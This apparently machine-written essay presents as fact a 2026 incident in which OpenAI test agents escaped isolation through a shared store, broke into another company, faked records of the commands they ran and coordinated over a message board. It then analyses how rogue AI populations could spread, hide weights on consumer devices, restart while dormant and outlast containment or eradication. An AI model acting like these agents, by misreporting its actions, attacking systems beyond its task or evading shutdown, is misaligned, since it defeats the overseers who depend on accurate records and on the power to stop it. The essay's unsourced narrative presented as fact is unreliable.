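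In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The examples Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automatic scoring, not people. Still, anyone trying to remove every trace of an intrusion needs accurate records, much as a doctor needs a test that can find the last leukaemia cells.

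The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by The Peak, wrote that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting "rogue internal deployments" at OpenAI after 12 July. That is correct, but it reflects how little outsiders have checked. Nobody has published evidence of such a deployment, and OpenAI's rebuilding and shutdowns would have removed many of the places where one could have survived.

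### A warning shot or careless engineering

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the incident far more serious than any earlier public case of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she says it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for new holes if they have the same motivations. She wants developers to find ways to train models that are not motivated to cheat, and she wants rules that apply to every company.

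The events of early July support part of her argument, since OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and agents soon found others. However, the fixes were narrow, and staff had restarted the same test with a similar shared store. The episode shows that closing individual routes was not enough, but it does not show that every possible test environment would have failed to hold the agents.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, argues in an interview published by the institute that basic engineering practices would have prevented the incident. She thinks talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The computer scientist Cal Newport also blames OpenAI's sloppiness. He argues that there was no "rogue" agent, because systems in this kind of test are designed to get round restrictions and break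 into servers.

The critics have a strong case about the engineering. OpenAI let agents that were supposed to be isolated share a software store, gave them impossible tasks and did not act on the warnings of May and June. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

Newport's other argument is less convincing. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw in its target program, and the task did not include breaking into another company. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead anyway. Whether that amounts to intent affects how people judge the models, but it made little difference to the clean-up, because OpenAI had to find the same keys, accounts and checkpoints either way. Stricter isolation might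 well have prevented this attack, but Cotra doubts that developers can keep such isolation secure as models improve, and one incident in a poorly isolated system is not enough evidence to settle that question.

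## Which reasoning fits a rogue AI population

If the agents in the July incident had copied the research model to other people's computers, OpenAI could not have ended the incident by switching off its own machines. Copies that run, and perhaps multiply, outside anyone's control make up a rogue AI population. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes that such a population would have no single off switch and no owner.

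### What planners have proposed

In November 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published an early analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. They judged that rogue copies could run on hidden clusters of computers, which authorities would find impractical to shut down. Such a population could still be too weak to do much damage.

METR later studied agents inside the companies that build them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected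 more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. These findings are compatible with the 2024 judgement, because a company can search its own computers far more thoroughly than anyone can search the world's.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide and threatens imminent catastrophe. One option is to shut down the internet, and the easiest target may be the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. But many other servers keep copies of the records, so most look-ups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names. Physically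 disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

Even a successful internet shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI, and people would then have to organise its eradication without the internet. Another option is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space, but covering the contiguous United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.

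Vermeer considers two kinds of software more promising, though speculative. A "hunter/killer" AI would spread between machines and remove rogue copies. Vermeer credits a colleague, Edward Geist, with the idea of "digital vermin", which would multiply on the same machines and use up the computing power that rogue copies need.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, arranges such measures in sequence. Authorities first contain the AI by cutting it off from the data centres, networks or power it depends on. It may survive this step, but they must neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, or the threat will return at nearly its old strength. Gruetzemacher would use hunters and vermin in the second step, because they cannot cut an AI off quickly. (Gruetzemacher was also a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, so the two proposals are not fully independent.)

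In both plans, containment is a temporary step before eradication, as it is in computer security. Neither plan would spare some rogue copies to hold back others, and nobody appears to have published a plan for applying adaptive therapy to AI. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) may come close, since it treats AI safety as a matter of reproduction, heredity and selection, and cites Day and Read's work on drug doses. Any comparison between rogue AI and adaptive therapy is therefore an inference from other fields.

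### Would spared copies restrain the others?

Adaptive therapy depends on crowding, which matters only if the population fills a large share of the space available to it. Suppose rogue copies use one ten-thousandth of the world's suitable computing power. Under the earlier formulas, sparing the susceptible copies would extend the time until resistant ones took over by at most about 0.01 per cent. If the takeover would otherwise take a year, the delay would be less than an hour.

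Rogue copies may be able to use only a small part of the world's computing power, however, because they need machines that they can break into or pay for. Rohlf (2024) points out in *AI Replication* that large language models need particular graphics chips, which most hijacked household devices lack. (Rohlf also thought that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, but later experiments have made that forecast outdated.) If rogue copies could reach only 20,000 suitable machines and already occupied half of them, sparing the susceptible copies could nearly double the time.

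Such a limit would probably not last. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that self-replication gets closer to working on cheaper hardware with each generation of models. Rogue agents could also find new ways into machines, as Kimwolf's operators did, or rent computers with money from crime or ordinary online work.

Susceptible copies could also become resistant without any mutation. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) compares agents with bacteria that exchange plasmids, small rings of DNA that can carry resistance from one species to another. Agents can pass on a useful strategy in a text or a file, even if they share no lineage. Susceptible cancer cells cannot acquire resistance from their neighbours in this way.

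A small change to the containment model shows how much this matters. Suppose each resistant copy passes its method to susceptible copies at a rate c. While resistant copies are rare, their numbers grow at about r(1 − N₀/K) + c if defenders spare the susceptible copies, and at about r if defenders remove them. Sparing susceptible copies therefore slows the resistant ones only if

c < r × N₀/K

Suppose the number of copies doubles every week when they have ample room to grow. If the population fills half its available space, sparing susceptible copies helps only if each resistant copy teaches resistance to fewer than one other copy about every three weeks. If the population fills a ten-thousandth of the space, the limit is one copy about every 280 years. The agents on OpenAI's main message board exchanged messages far more often than that.

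Rogue copies may also work together, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did. If that is typical, a spared copy is more likely to help a resistant one than to crowd it out.

A doctor spares susceptible cells because nothing else can fill the tumour's space, but defenders could fill computers with self-replicating programs of their own, called digital vermin. If vermin occupied 90 per cent of the computing power within reach, resistant copies of the rogue AI would grow at about a tenth of their uncrowded rate, and defenders wouldn't need to spare any rogue copies. Vermeer doubts that vermin could compete with a powerful rogue AI, and they would also use computing power that people need. A built-in kill switch would help people remove the vermin afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first. Repairing vulnerable machines is safer because it reduces the available space without releasing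 another self-replicating program.

### Could a clean-up reach zero?

Suppose defenders search for 10,000 running copies and have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none survive is about 0.005 per cent (0.999^10,000). If ten survive and their number then doubles every week, there will be 10,000 again in about ten weeks.

| Chance of finding each copy | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
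|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | Practically zero |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.9999% | 0.01 | 99% |

Copies of the same model have much in common, though, so the searches may not be independent. Suppose a weakness shared by all the copies gives defenders a 99 per cent chance of finding every one. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a tenth of the copies escape. Defenders still find 99.9 per cent of copies on average, leaving an average of ten survivors, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.005 per cent to 99 per cent.

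Rohlf suggests creating such a weakness on purpose by building models that identify themselves to the machines they communicate with. Rohlf admits that bad actors could remove this feature or leave it out of their own models. Rogue agents that knew about it might do the same.

Defenders could also combine methods, as doctors combine drugs. Two searches that each miss one copy in 1,000, for unrelated reasons, together miss one in a million, which gives a 99 per cent chance of finding every copy in a population of 10,000. Using them one after the other is much riskier if the population has time to regrow in between. The ten survivors of the first search could multiply into 10,000 copies that can all evade it, and the second search would again leave about ten.

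Defenders may not need to remove every running copy, because a small group could die out on its own. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that work together to take over computing resources and start more agents. The population grows if each attempt adds more agents, on average, than defenders remove during it. A larger group is more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. This pattern is called the Allee effect, and some cancer cells also show it.

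Their formula for the critical size can be written as

critical size = T × [(1 − p)/(1 − q)]^(1/β)

Here T is the size of a tested group, p is its chance of success, and q is the chance of success needed for gains to equal losses. β measures how much a larger group helps. In an example with invented figures, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs to succeed 20 per cent of the time to maintain its size, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4 per cent, but a population above the critical size of about 463 would still grow, even if the individual agents did not improve.

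Crawley and Tanaka use the model to argue that safety tests on small groups are not enough. The model also implies that defenders who reduced 10,000 copies to ten would not necessarily face 10,000 again ten weeks later. If the critical size were 463, the ten would tend to disappear as long as defenders kept removing copies at the same rate. But nobody knows whether real agents have a critical size. OpenAI's published data on teams of agents in cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents, and the model assumes that computing power does not run short.

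A threshold would not remove stored weights, the files people or agents can use to start new copies. Crawley and Tanaka describe three ways a population can add agents, and each leaves the weights in a different place.

| How new agents start | Where the weights are | What can restart the population |
|---|---|---|
| They use stolen access to a company's model | On the company's computers | The company's model, if stolen access still works |
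| They run a stolen copy of the weights | On unknown machines | Any surviving copy of the file |
| They run a model that anyone can download | On machines around the world, mostly in lawful use | Any of those public copies |

In the first case, the company can stop every copy by switching off the model or blocking the stolen access. In the second, defenders also have to find files that do nothing noticeable until they are run. Gruetzemacher imagines a rogue AI that hides its weights across many consumer devices, with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions ease. A search for running agents would miss the AI while it was dormant. In the third case, removing every running copy would be elimination at best, because defenders would still have to guard against a restart.

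### Would the remaining copies stay tolerable?

Even a small remnant of a rogue population could become more dangerous over time because it could write new versions of itself, whereas Conficker needed its author to write them. In one test in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), a process outside the agent's control kept shutting down copies of a service the agent was maintaining. The agent first tried to add more copies in the same place, then changed its approach when that failed.

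*Interactive Alignment* warns that weak defences give rogue agents a dangerous training signal, much as weak doses of an antibiotic can select for resistance. It also notes that agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead, so they might prepare for a countermeasure nobody has used yet. Rohlf doubts that the prospect of arrest, which may deter a malware author, would deter an AI agent.

A contained population could improve only so much. Rohlf argued that income from ordinary online work would probably not pay for training a new model, although it could pay for adjusting an existing one. Companies and governments could also guard new chips more closely, leaving a population that runs on older stolen machines to fall behind. But its agents could switch to a better model as soon as a developer released one publicly.

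In the example from Crawley and Tanaka, small changes have a large effect on the critical size. If better agents raised the chance of success for a group of 16 from 10 to 15 per cent, the critical size would drop from 463 to about 90. If defenders instead relaxed and removed copies half as fast, it would drop to 16. In either case, a shrinking population of 300 would begin to grow.

A low annual risk also adds up. A contained population with a 2 per cent chance of breaking out each year would have about a 45 per cent chance of doing so within 30 years. Eradication would end that risk, although a failed attempt might increase it by leaving the copies hardest to find.

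### The best case for containment

An advocate of containment can accept most of this and still argue that eradication is the wrong goal. If the weights are public, nobody can remove every copy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no party could enforce a shutdown once a self-sustaining population was in the wild. RAND ran an exercise four times in which players acting as the US president's senior security advisers responded to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so widely.

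An attempt at eradication could also do more harm than the rogue AI. Gruetzemacher's most extreme measures include shutting down power systems, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends a shutdown only when the harm from the AI is roughly as great as the harm from the shutdown. Few tolerable populations would do that much harm, so a government might reasonably leave a small one alone.

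Containment might also make the population less harmful. If defenders hunt all rogue copies equally, harmless ones have no advantage, and the trait most likely to spread is the ability to hide. If defenders hunt only the harmful ones, copies that support themselves through ordinary work could multiply in their place. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) similarly argues that AI development resembles domestication, because people choose which systems to keep and can favour traits such as docility. This argument for containment may appeal most to biologists, since selection would help the defenders.

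### Why selection might favour hidden harm

The argument from domestication applies mainly to AI systems under human control. Farmers can breed docile animals because they decide which ones reproduce, but by definition nobody decides that for a rogue population. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes how digital organisms evolving without human direction have produced parasites, deception and arms races, although researchers have kept these experiments in closed environments.

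Defenders would have to influence AI reproduction by accurately removing harmful copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models natural selection in human and AI populations that affect each other. In this model, if targeting falls below a minimum accuracy, selection favours no alignment with human interests, even if AI lineages cannot restore themselves.

Suppose harmful copies double every month, while harmless ones increase by only 50 per cent because theft earns more than honest work. Each month defenders remove 40 per cent of the harmful copies and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the harmless ones. The harmful copies then increase by 20 per cent a month and the harmless ones by 35 per cent, so the harmless share of the population rises. If defenders remove only 30 per cent of the harmful copies, those copies increase by 40 per cent a month and their share rises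 instead.

Even in the better case, the number of harmful copies grows almost ninefold in a year. Total harm increases even though the average copy becomes less harmful. To reduce the number of harmful copies, defenders would have to remove more than half of them every month, and at that rate they would be well on the way to eradication.

Defenders can remove only the copies they recognise as harmful. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) raises the possibility that safety penalties select for concealed misbehaviour. A capable agent might also behave well while it is weak and cause harm later, in which case years of good behaviour would be poor evidence that the population is safe. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that competition between agents can also eliminate safer variants, because safety checks take effort that rivals can put into the task.

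A stronger argument for containment is that eradication may be impossible or too expensive. But this supports keeping the population as small as defenders can manage, not deliberately sparing copies. If defenders cannot eradicate a rogue population, it seems better to suppress it as completely as possible, as HIV treatment does with the virus, because spared copies are more likely to teach or assist the others than to restrain them.

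### Weak swarms and capable rogues

How far defenders should go depends on what the population can do and how widely it has established itself. Gruetzemacher uses these two factors to distinguish four kinds of hostile AI. The responses in the last column combine Gruetzemacher's proposals with the reasoning from other fields.

| Kind of population | Capability | Foothold | Response that fits best |
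|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rogue | Low | Small | Remove it and repair the route it used |
| Swarm of replicating agents | Modest | Wide | Keep it as small as possible, and eliminate it where that is affordable |
| Newly escaped capable system | High | Small | Eradicate it immediately |
| Entrenched capable system | High | Wide | Cut it off, then eradicate it before restoring its access |

There is little need for a theory of containment when a rogue AI is only a nuisance, because removing it takes little effort. METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that companies could at that time have shut down any rogue deployment on their own systems if they were determined to. This may not be true for newer models.

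Containment is most likely to work against a swarm spread across cloud services and household computers. Each agent is fairly weak, but as with a botnet, there are too many to remove completely. People already tolerate some malicious software because removing all of it would cost too much. Defenders could repair machines, cancel stolen accounts and block the agents' communications without shutting down the internet. They would also need to measure the swarm's size separately from the damage it did, since it could grow without causing noticeable damage. This is control in the public health sense, and it would have to continue indefinitely.

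For a capable system that has just escaped, speed matters most. If defenders have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each copy, their chance of removing every copy is about 90 per cent when there are 100 and 0.005 per cent when there are 10,000. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment may not work if an AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Waiting to see whether the population is tolerable could therefore use up the only period in which eradication is likely to succeed.

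A capable system that is already entrenched would be the hardest to deal with. Even a few copies might be too many to tolerate, since they could do great harm or rebuild the population, and nobody has shown that people could remove such a system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. Hunter programs would have an advantage because they could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But Vermeer suspects that a hunter free enough to beat the rogue AI might be impossible to control. Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is essential, because there may be no effective way to end it.

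Gruetzemacher also points to preparations that would make an entrenched AI system easier to remove. Engineers could keep physical off switches at power plants that no cyberattack can bypass, and could design robots to stop working without regular authorisation from human-controlled equipment. Governments could stockpile food and medical supplies for a long shutdown. Without these supplies, they might have to restore the networks before they had removed the AI, and any dormant copies could start again.

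Defenders may have to act before they know which kind of population they face. In the RAND exercise, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI for the attack. A capable AI that hid well could also look like a weak swarm. Mistaking a weak swarm for a capable system would do serious harm if defenders shut down power or communications in response, but much less if they only searched more widely and made repairs faster. Those targeted measures are therefore a sensible first response to either kind, while a national shutdown needs much stronger evidence that the AI is dangerous and that cutting it off would work.
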